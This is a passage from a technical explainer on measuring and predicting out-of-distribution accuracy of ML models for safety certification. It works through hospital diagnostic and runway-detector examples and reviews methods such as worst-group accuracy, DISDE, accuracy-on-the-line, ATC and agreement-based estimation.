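| 3 | 2,500 | 150 | 94% | ±0.9 points |
| 4 | 500 | 145 | 71% | ±4.0 points |

### Pooled, average and worst-site accuracy

Write n_g for the number of cases at hospital g and Acc_g for the share that the model gets right there. There are three common ways to summarise OOD accuracy:

Pooled accuracy = Σ n_g·Acc_g / Σ n_g = 93.95%

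Mean over hospitals = (1/4)·Σ Acc_g = 89%

Worst-group accuracy = the smallest Acc_g = 71%

Pooled accuracy predicts how often the model will be right if the four hospitals keep sending cases in the same proportions. A central laboratory that reads scans for only these hospitals could use it. The mean over hospitals estimates how well the model does at a typical hospital, which matters to a company planning to sell it to similar hospitals. But if the approval lets each hospital rely on the model, the safety claim has to hold at each one, and the certifier needs the result from the worst-performing hospital. Hospital 4 supplied only 5% of the cases, so its 29% error rate barely affects the pooled accuracy.

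Worst-group accuracy has weaknesses too. It gives no information about the other groups, and it tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even if the model's true accuracy is the same in every group. If a model's true accuracy is 95% at each of 20 hospitals and each supplies 100 cases, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 91%.

Raising the worst-group score can also lower the scores of larger groups. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. One network had ordinary training, while another was shown all four combinations of bird and background equally often.

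| Group | Training images | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| Whole test set | | 85.8% | 92.3% |

Balanced training raised worst-group accuracy by 28.5 points and overall test accuracy by 6.5 points. But the test set contains a larger share of the rare combinations than the training set. If the groups were as common in use as in training, balanced training would lower overall accuracy from 97.0% to 95.3%. Kumar used one data set and trained each network once, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. The table is still more informative than any single score, because a reader can reweight the results for a different mix of groups.

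### Drops from in-distribution accuracy

Researchers often report how far accuracy falls from its in-distribution level:

Absolute drop = Acc_ID − Acc_OOD

Relative drop = (Acc_ID − Acc_OOD) / Acc_ID

If the diagnostic model scored 97% on held-out data, its pooled accuracy at the four hospitals is 3.05 points lower, a relative drop of 3.1%. Its error rate about doubles, from 3% to 6.05%, and at hospital 4 it is almost ten times the in-distribution rate. Error rates are therefore a better guide to safety than relative drops in accuracy, which can make a large increase in errors look small.

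A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't mean a better model. A model that falls from 95% to 75% loses more accuracy than one that falls from 80% to 65%, but it makes fewer errors on the new data. Researchers use a measure called effective robustness to compare a model's OOD accuracy with the OOD accuracy expected from its ID accuracy. A drop also doesn't show whether the new cases were unfamiliar or just harder, so the report should include results from any comparison model trained on data from the new site.

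### Corruption error and severity curves

A model tested on ImageNet-C gets 75 error rates, one for each corruption and severity level. Hendrycks and Dietterich combine them in two steps. For each corruption c, they add up the model's error rates E at the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012:

CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + E_3,c + E_4,c + E_5,c) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

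The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps corruptions that are hard for every model from dominating the average.

Corruption error is a model's error rate divided by AlexNet's on the same corruption, so it should not be read as a failure rate. If AlexNet is wrong on 60% of blurred images and a newer model on 30%, the newer model's corruption error for blur is 50%. It would also be 50% if the two models were wrong on 90% and 45%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. This version measures how much corruption adds to the error, so a model that is already poor on clean images can still score well.

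A certifier can learn more from a separate curve of accuracy or error against severity for each corruption. The runway detector's failure rate rises steeply with noise but slowly with fog. If the requirement were a failure rate below 30%, the detector would meet it at every tested level of fog but fail it even in mild noise. The curve is most useful when severity is measured in physical units, such as metres of visibility, because an operator can then check whether today's weather is within the tested range.

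### Confidence and abstention

Many models attach a confidence to each answer. A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n)·|Acc_b − Conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Pooling can also make this measure misleading. Suppose the diagnostic model assigns 94% confidence to every answer at all four hospitals. Its pooled accuracy is 93.95%, so its calibration error is only 0.05 points. But the model is underconfident by two points at hospital 1 and overconfident by 23 points at hospital 4. A doctor at hospital 4 who trusted the stated confidence would expect 30 errors in 500 cases and get 145.

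A model whose confidence varies can abstain, which means passing a case to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. Two figures describe the result:

Coverage = cases the model answers / all cases

Selective error = wrong answers / cases the model answers

The error rate on answered cases and the referral rate are each easy to improve alone, since a model that answers almost nothing makes almost no mistakes, and one that answers everything makes no referrals. Suppose the developer sets the threshold so that the model refers 10% of familiar cases. At hospital 4, the same threshold might refer 200 of the 500 cases, including 90 of the 145 that the model would have got wrong. The model would still be wrong on 55 of the 300 cases it answered, or 18%, and staff would have four times as many referrals as planned.

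Some papers report the error at a fixed abstention rate, such as 10%, on the OOD data. To get exactly 10%, the evaluator has to choose the confidence threshold after seeing the new cases. A hospital has to choose it before seeing them, so evaluators should do the same and then report coverage and selective error for each site. Abstention is also useful only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and the section on detecting unfamiliar inputs covers how often that is true.

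### Thousands of images can still be only three hospitals

The margins in the first table cover only the luck of which cases each hospital happened to supply. They don't cover the luck of which hospitals took part. Suppose that a model's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of σ. If an evaluator tests it at k hospitals with n cases each, and its average accuracy is a, the standard error of the mean over hospitals is roughly:

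√( σ²/k + a(1 − a)/(k·n) )

If a system's mean accuracy across hospitals (a) is 95%, with a standard deviation between hospitals (σ) of 3 points, then testing it on 1,000 cases from each of three hospitals gives a standard error of 1.8 points. Testing it on 100,000 cases from each reduces the standard error only to 1.7 points, while spreading the original 3,000 cases over 30 hospitals reduces it to 0.7.

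A simple way to get an interval by domain is to treat each hospital's accuracy as one observation. Hospitals 1 to 3 have a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of one point. With only three observations, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 92.5% to 97.5%, and the 95% prediction interval for one more hospital is about 90% to 100%. Hospital 4, at 71%, is far below both.

Including hospital 4 widens the interval for the mean to 89% plus or minus 19 points, with an impossible upper limit of 108%. The calculation assumes that accuracies at different hospitals follow a bell curve, and four hospitals are too few to check this. With so few domains, the evaluator should report every result and treat the interval as a rough warning. With dozens of domains, the evaluator can instead repeatedly resample whole hospitals and measure how much the mean changes. Resampling individual scans would make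 the interval too narrow.

Accuracy also varies between training runs. In the Camelyon17 tumour test, the ten training runs give a 95% interval of about 66% to 75% for average accuracy at the fifth hospital, but about 55% to 85% for a single further run. A developer should therefore report the submitted model's own score and, separately, the spread between runs, which shows how much the score could change if the model is retrained. All ten runs were tested on the same hospital, so adding more would not show how accuracy varies between hospitals.

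Results reported by group can be unreliable when some groups are small. Delzer and Bender built a version of Camelyon17 in which a hospital's colour cast almost always matched the diagnosis. The validation set had 200 images, with only two from each of the two groups that broke the pattern. A network scored 99.0% on the whole validation set, but its average over the four groups was 75.0% because it got both images in one rare group wrong and everything else right. On a test set with 1,700 images per group, the group average was 55.3% and the worst group's accuracy was 9.2%.

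One more mistake on a rare validation image would have lowered the group average by 12.5 points. Delzer and Bender had also kept the version of the network that did best on the validation images, which favours versions that were lucky on the rare ones. But a tiny group doesn't always make the score too high. Of the nine networks they trained, five had a higher group average on the validation images than on the test images, and four had a lower one. Most of the differences were three points or less. A report should give the number of cases behind every group score, so that readers can recognise a figure that depends on two images. If a group has two correct answers out of two, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 16% to 100%.

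### Finding out why accuracy fell

A developer who knows only that accuracy fell can't tell whether to collect more data, change the inputs or revise the labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method that separates the effect of changed inputs (covariate shift) from the effect of a changed relation between inputs and answers (concept shift).

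Write r_tr(x) for the model's expected loss on input x if the correct answers follow the training relation, and r_te(x) for the loss if they follow the new one. The two can only be compared on inputs that occur in both settings. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives an input a high density only if it is common in both:

s(x) ∝ p_tr(x)·p_te(x) / (p_tr(x) + p_te(x))

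The increase in loss then splits into three terms:

R_te − R_tr = (E_S[r_tr] − E_tr[r_tr]) + (E_S[r_te] − E_S[r_tr]) + (E_te[r_te] − E_S[r_te])

The increase in loss under a distribution shift can be split into three terms. The first is the loss added when familiar but difficult inputs become more common. The second is the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, measured on inputs that both distributions share. The third is the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

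Suppose 80% of a runway detector's training images show daylight and 20% show dusk, and these shares are reversed in service. Under the training labels, the detector fails on 5% of daylight images and 20% of dusk images. In service, a new labelling rule raises these rates to 10% and 25%. Together, the two changes raise the overall failure rate from 8% to 22%. The shared distribution is half daylight and half dusk, with a failure rate of 12.5% under the old rule and 17.5% under the new one. Of the 14-point increase, 4.5 points come from more dusk images that resemble the training data, 5 from the new rule, and 4.5 from the further move towards dusk.

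With real data, nobody knows the densities, so the evaluator trains a second classifier to tell whether an input came from the training data or the new data. If the two sets are equally large, each example's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the other set. Examples that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct set therefore get little weight. The evaluator then calculates the weighted average loss on each set and takes the difference.

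Cai and colleagues tried this on census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew what the answer should be.

| Training data and test data | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland, without data on education | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Only people aged up to 25, then all ages | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 17.2 points |
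| Too many people aged up to 25, then all ages | 2.0 points | 0.3 points | 5.2 points |

Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, mostly because people with the same recorded details had different chances of being employed in the two states. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and the model had no information on education. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Where older people were underrepresented, giving them more weight in the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

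The method can also show why a remedy fails. On satellite images from later years, Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with a technique that makes a network's internal features look alike in old and new images. The technique reduced the loss due to changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the loss due to a changed relation between features and answers rose from about zero to 5.3 points, so the total hardly improved.

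DISDE needs labelled data from the new setting, and it works only for losses that are averages over cases, which excludes worst-group accuracy. It also needs inputs that overlap between the two settings, but the chest X-rays from Zech and colleagues' two main sources were so easy to tell apart that hardly any would count as shared. An evaluator can run the decomposition on a network's internal features or on recorded facts such as age and scanner type. A "changed relation" may then only mean that these features leave out something important, and deciding what is missing still takes someone who knows the subject.

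In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied DISDE to tables of census and traffic records. They used their benchmark, WhyShift, to compare 22 training methods on five data sets. They also examined 169 pairs of places or years in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. The changed relation between inputs and outcomes accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2% of the pairs, although the paper's introduction says it was the main cause in 80%.

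In WhyShift, a model trained in New York to predict whether a taxi ride would take more than 30 minutes lost 16.1 points of accuracy in Bogotá, all of it from concept shift, a change in the relation between the recorded features and the outcome. Rides with the same recorded features can take longer in another city for reasons that are not in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that such missing information makes concept shift common in tabular data, whereas an image usually contains most of what is needed to label it. Their sample is limited, because many of the pairs share the same starting state and all come from economics or transport. WhyShift did not test medical records, but these are also tables with much left out, so the result is a reason to check for concept shift there.

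In one case, a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, mainly among college-educated people in jobs such as management, law and teaching. Liu and colleagues guessed that language mattered, since most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. Adding each person's English proficiency to the data reduced the loss to 2.1 points. This made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a diagnosis for one site may not apply to another.

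### Better on average, worse on most images

Reporting results by hospital assumes that hospitals are the right groups. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for weaknesses that this kind of grouping doesn't reveal. Models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on a whole OOD test set, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that shortcuts do little harm in practice.

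The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each data set and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. An algorithm called OODSelect then searched for a subset of those examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. The team checked each subset on models not used in the search.

Models were trained on four public collections of chest X-rays and tested on a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set of 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images.

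These results can both be true because a large difference on the other images can outweigh a small one on the subset. In an invented example, model A scores 90% on familiar data and model B scores 80%. On the 77% of new images in the subset, A scores 70% and B scores 72%. On the remaining 23%, A scores 90% and B scores 60%. A's overall OOD accuracy is therefore 74.6%, against 69.2% for B, although B is more accurate on the subset. The two-point gap on the subset is a guess, since a correlation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

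One fair objection is that a search for a bad subset will tend to find one. Salaudeen and colleagues partly answer it. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The pattern was weaker but still present when the models used for the search and for the check had different designs. The search also didn't work equally well on every dataset. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of the 3,929 test images.

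The patients in these subsets are harder to describe. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race and how common certain conditions and medical devices were, but these differences don't define a group that a hospital could recognise. When the team used language models to describe other subsets, the results were inconsistent. Without a way to identify these patients, a certifier can't restrict a system's use to exclude them.

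Few developers can train thousands of models for one approval, but they can compare the submitted model with an earlier, less accurate version on every group they can identify from the records, such as age band, scanner or diagnosis. If the earlier version does better on some group, the submitted model may have gained its accuracy from a shortcut that fails on that group.

### What a good report contains

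Yu and colleagues argue that, since no method handles every kind of shift, it is more useful to identify where a model works and where it fails than to look for one that always wins. A report written for that purpose needs more than a score. For the four hospitals, it might include the following:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| The shift | New hospitals with different scanners and patients, but the same definition of disease |
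| How the evaluator obtained the data | Every eligible scan over three months, labelled independently by two radiologists, with the number of scans excluded and the reasons |
| How the developer selected the model | Version and thresholds fixed using only the training hospitals, before a single test attempt |
| Results by domain | Cases, errors, calibration and referrals for each hospital, then for each scanner and patient group |
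| Uncertainty | The margin at each hospital, the spread between hospitals, and the spread between training runs |
| Explanation of any loss | How much came from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation, with the evidence |
| Conditions not tested | Children, portable scanners, hospitals in other countries |

The evaluator should report false alarms and missed cases separately, because the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. An accuracy of 71% at hospital 4 could reflect 145 missed diagnoses or 145 unnecessary referrals, which would be very different findings.

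The evaluator can list the untested conditions most easily by going through each clause of the operational design domain and recording how many test cases meet it. If the domain allows portable scanners but no test case used one, the developer can test the system with them or the certifier can exclude them from the approval.

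## Can out-of-distribution accuracy be predicted without labelled test data?

Labelling the data is often the most laborious part of an OOD test. A hospital can export 10,000 recent scans in an afternoon, but radiologists may need weeks to label them. Researchers have therefore tried to predict a model's accuracy in new conditions from information that is easier to get, such as its accuracy on familiar data or its outputs on unlabelled new cases. Some of these predictions are within one or two percentage points of the true accuracy, but others are off by more than ten. The methods are least reliable when a model depends on a shortcut.

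### Accuracy on the line

The simplest proposal is that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example, to modern neural networks. For each pair of data sets, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

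The points often fell close to a straight line after the team rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%. The line has a slope a and an intercept b:

Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD) = a·Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID) + b

R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

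| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | A second set collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same kind of photograph with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations | 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the rest |

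*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line with slope a = 0.946 and intercept b = −0.309 for ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of ImageNet's test set. For a model with 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, Φ⁻¹(0.829) = 0.95. The line gives 0.946 × 0.95 − 0.309 = 0.59, so the predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 is Φ(0.59) = 72.2%. Recht and colleagues' best model scored exactly 82.9% on ImageNet and 72.2% on ImageNetV2.

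On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or using as little as 1% of the training images moved it along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but not off it. In these experiments, improving in-distribution accuracy was the most reliable way to improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

But under some shifts, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy did not have a clear linear relationship. On the Camelyon17 tumour images, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Plain Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 photographs gave an R² of only 0.44. Noise with the same covariance as the photographs (roughly, the same relations between pixels) raised it to 0.93.

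Miller and colleagues use a simple model to show how a line can arise. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of data points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, Φ⁻¹(Acc) is the distance from a cloud's centre to the decision boundary divided by the cloud's spread, so the shift multiplies it by about α/γ. The random movement hardly matters when the data have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. If α/γ is 0.8, every linear classifier with 90% ID accuracy falls to about 85%.

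This result holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. If the shift moves the data along the direction that some models rely on most, the linear relationship can disappear. This could happen if some models rely on a shortcut that stops working at a new hospital.

### Effective robustness

A line also provides a baseline for judging individual models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a 2020 paper that compared 204 ImageNet models, defined effective robustness as the height of a model above the line:

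Effective robustness = Acc_OOD − (OOD accuracy that the line gives for the model's Acc_ID)

A model that scores 82.9% on ImageNet and 76% on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of 3.8 points. By the same kind of measurement, CLIP is 36 points more accurate on drawings than ImageNet-trained models that are equally accurate on photographs.

Effective robustness can be positive even when a model has become less accurate. Suppose a developer changes the training method, and the model's accuracy falls from 82.9% to 70% on ImageNet and from 72.2% to 62% on ImageNetV2. The line gives 57.4% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 70% on ImageNet, so the new version is 4.6 points above the line but makes more errors on both sets than the old one. The 2020 paper therefore adds relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method produces, which is −10.2 points here. A useful method should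 improve both measures. Few of the models tested in the paper did, and none had large values of both.

Calculating the line requires testing many models on labelled data from the new conditions. A developer can use the line if others have already tested their models on the same shift, but not for a new hospital that has no labelled data.

### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

The line relating ID to OOD accuracy can also slope downwards. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each 100 times, combining ten new seeds with training lengths of one to ten passes through the data. Among models built from the same network, longer training tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and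 lower OOD accuracy.

The trend was hard to see among these 1,000 models because their ID accuracies were similar. It became obvious when the team added models trained to rely on different features from one another. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as the models fitted the training hospitals more closely.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they compared too narrow a range of models. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. They also found inverse correlations to some extent in four of five other data sets, this time with well-known training methods. One was Waterbirds, where Kumar's two networks show the same trade-off. Balanced training greatly improved the worst group's accuracy but would slightly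 lower accuracy on the training mix, so a developer who chose by ID accuracy would pick the network that does much worse on the worst group.

Mislabelled training data can also reverse the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When the team gave each label a 50% chance of corruption and trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Stopping training before that point restored a positive but weaker correlation.

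Their explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the task. Those details rarely affect its answers on familiar data, but a shift that changes them can affect many answers. In a simulation with linear models, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the share of wrong labels was fixed and a larger dataset therefore contained more of them to memorise. Labels as bad as those in the satellite experiment should be rare in a certification project, so the result is mainly a reason to check the labels and to stop training before a model fits every example.

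ID accuracy may predict OOD accuracy even less well for the worst-performing group. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied shifts in how strongly an example's source predicts its label, as in the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Over five training runs, worst-group accuracy on ID data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy on OOD data.

### What a straight line says about shortcuts

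*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the line is evidence about the test sets, whereas some researchers have read it as evidence that shortcuts do little harm in practice. The paper derives conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and shows that a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy should not appear when those conditions hold. If the correlation does appear, the shortcut probably still works in the new data, or at least does not harm the models that use it.

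Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports an audit of image data sets from DomainBed and WILDS. Many of them showed a positive linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A high score on such a data set is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts. The paper recommends testing for shortcuts on data sets without this relationship, and warns against averaging scores over both kinds. Its later abstract suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old associations.

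The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy is defensible because many natural shifts follow it. For example, land-use mapping systems have to work on satellite images from later years, and Miller and colleagues did not choose that shift to make their models look good. If a system will face only shifts that follow the trend, higher ID accuracy benefits its users whether or not the test set would reveal that the system relies on a shortcut.

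The two positions are compatible, because the critics question what the line shows about shortcuts and don't dispute that it exists. But a certifier can rarely know in advance which kind of shift a new site will involve. Salaudeen and colleagues found in their study of aggregated results that a rising line for a whole test set can also hide a falling one for most of its images. A high R² is calculated across models that range from very poor to very good, but the developer of a safety-critical system usually has to choose among a few good models with similar scores, for which the line is least informative.

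### Reweighting known conditions

If the new conditions are a different mixture of familiar ones, an evaluator can calculate the expected accuracy from existing labels. Suppose a detector is right on 98% of daytime images and 80% of night images, and 90% of the training data are from daytime. Its ID accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%. If an operator's flight schedule has only 40% of approaches by day, the expected accuracy is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 80% = 87.2%.

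The general method gives each old example x a weight, w(x) = p_te(x)/p_tr(x), which says how much more common such examples are in the new data:

R_te(f) = E[w(X)·ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P_tr

Here each daytime image has a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and each night image a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6.

The formula is exact only for covariate shift, where the correct answer for a given input stays the same. It also fails if the new data include conditions that the old data lack, because there are no examples of those conditions to reweight. If the data are split only into day and night, the images in each group must also be similar between the old and new data. If nights at the new airport are darker, or its runway lights are unfamiliar, the old figure of 80% no longer applies.

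Large weights also make an estimate less precise. If only 100 of the evaluator's 1,000 labelled images are from night, the estimate of 87.2% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.7 percentage points. About 190 labelled images from the new conditions would give an equally precise estimate without any assumption about the shift.

### Thresholded confidence

Often nobody knows which conditions have changed, but averaging the model's confidence in each answer gives a crude estimate of its accuracy. This estimate is usually too high for new data because models tend to be overconfident there. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the confidences only to sort cases into those above and below a threshold.

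If a model is wrong on 10% of its labelled validation cases, the evaluator finds the confidence threshold that 10% of those cases fall below, then applies it to the unlabelled new cases. If 25% of the new cases fall below the threshold, the predicted accuracy is 75%. The method only requires the number of low-confidence cases to stay equal to the number of errors as conditions change, so the low-confidence cases need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

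Garg and colleagues compared the predictions with the true accuracy on many data sets. The table gives the average size of the error, in percentage points, for three methods. For all three, the team first calibrated the confidences on familiar data, although this does not affect the second method.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement between two copies of the model | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
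| Natural shifts from ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last four rows, each class was a broad category, and the "new kinds" were members missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds in a class of dogs. ATC was the best of the three methods in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large to base any approval on.

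ATC fails if a model remains confident when it is wrong. Model A, which diagnosed disease from a mark left by the first hospital's equipment, was right on 95% of scans there and 50% at the second hospital. If the mark is just as clear on the second hospital's scans, the model will be just as confident, about 5% of cases will fall below the threshold, and ATC will predict 95% accuracy.

### Agreement between models

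An evaluator can also count how often separately trained models give the same answer, which doesn't require labels. Baek and colleagues looked at more than 20 OOD test sets and found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows a line as well. When accuracy followed a line, so did agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

An evaluator trains several networks and counts how often each pair agrees on ID data and on OOD data. After the probit rescaling, the evaluator fits a line through the pairs' agreement rates and uses that line to convert each network's ID accuracy into a predicted OOD accuracy. For ImageNetV2, the line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. It predicts 74.2% accuracy for the model that scores 82.9% on ImageNet, two percentage points above the true figure.

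Baek and colleagues also developed a version that uses the submitted model's agreement with the others. Its average error was under 1.5 points on most shifts where the linear relationship held, but 2.1 points on ImageNetV2 and 3.9 points on one of the CIFAR-10 copies. The evaluator needs at least three networks, but they can be versions saved during a single training run. Using saved versions gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests.

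An advantage of this approach over ATC is that the evaluator can check whether the agreement points form a line before trusting the estimate. On Camelyon17, neither the agreement points (R² = 0.23) nor the accuracy points (R² = 0.26) formed a line. This approach's prediction error there was 5.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for ATC.

The matching slopes have been observed in neural networks, but nobody has fully explained them. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes differed for other kinds of model, such as random forests. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that language models adapted from different base models to answer questions also had matching lines. Its results for damaged ImageNet pictures were worse. Even excluding the shifts where agreement correlated weakly, the predictions missed the true accuracy by an average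 of 14% to 15% of its value.

Networks that share a shortcut can agree on wrong answers. If every network had learned the equipment mark, they would agree as often at the second hospital as at the first. The agreement points would lie close to a line, so the check would pass, but the predicted accuracy would be far too high. Adding a network that relies on the real sign of disease would expose the problem. If its errors are independent of model A's, the two disagree on 14% of scans at the first hospital and 50% at the second.

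Some newer methods use evidence from outside the model under test. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on that model become less reliable under shift, because the shift biases the model's answers. It therefore adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. This should help if the second model does not share the first one's shortcuts, which is difficult to check for a model trained on web data.

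### How the methods compare

Researchers had tested most of these methods on different models and a limited range of data sets. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 OOD data sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each method and data set, it ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. It counted a method as effective on a data set if the correlation was above 0.7.

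ATC, agreement, neighbourhood invariance and COTT did best overall. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model gives the same answer when the evaluator slightly alters the input. COTT measures how much the model's predicted labels on the new data differ from the true labels in the validation data, taking the model's confidence into account.

| Data set | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Effective methods out of ten |
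|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 1 |
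| CelebA (faces), worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

Results were mixed even on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used the most. Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, but only four were effective on corrupted ImageNet pictures and two on a smaller version of corrupted ImageNet. On natural shifts, the number of effective methods ranged from nine to none. On the last three data sets, which involved a group that went against a strong spurious correlation, several methods ranked the models in almost the reverse of their true order. An evaluator who used COTT to choose a model for chest X-rays would have tended to pick one of the worst.

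Yu and colleagues suggest that misplaced confidence is responsible. In CelebA, most blond people in the training pictures are women. Models learn to treat a man's face as a sign that the hair is not blond, so they misclassify blond men with high confidence. The team also tested five methods on each object class in the PACS pictures to check whether small groups are difficult in themselves. These classes have no strong spurious correlation, and the methods' average correlation for each class was between 0.64 and 0.79. PACS differs from the face and X-ray data in other ways too, but the comparison supports their explanation.

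One method, which compares a model's average confidence on new and familiar data, predicted accuracy well on Waterbirds, with a correlation of 0.83. On CheXpert its correlation was −0.75, and an evaluator without labels could not have known which result to expect.

The rankings also don't reflect the size of the errors. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still get a perfect correlation. Yu and colleagues chose correlation because most of the ten methods produce a score rather than an accuracy, but a certifier usually has to decide whether one model is good enough rather than pick the best of 30.

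Researchers continue to develop better estimators. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh et al., 2025) estimates accuracy from a network's raw output scores, which contain information that is lost when the network converts them into probabilities. It reports accurate estimates across a wide range of shifts. However, even a better estimator cannot recover information about the new labels that is absent from its inputs.

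### Why every method needs an assumption

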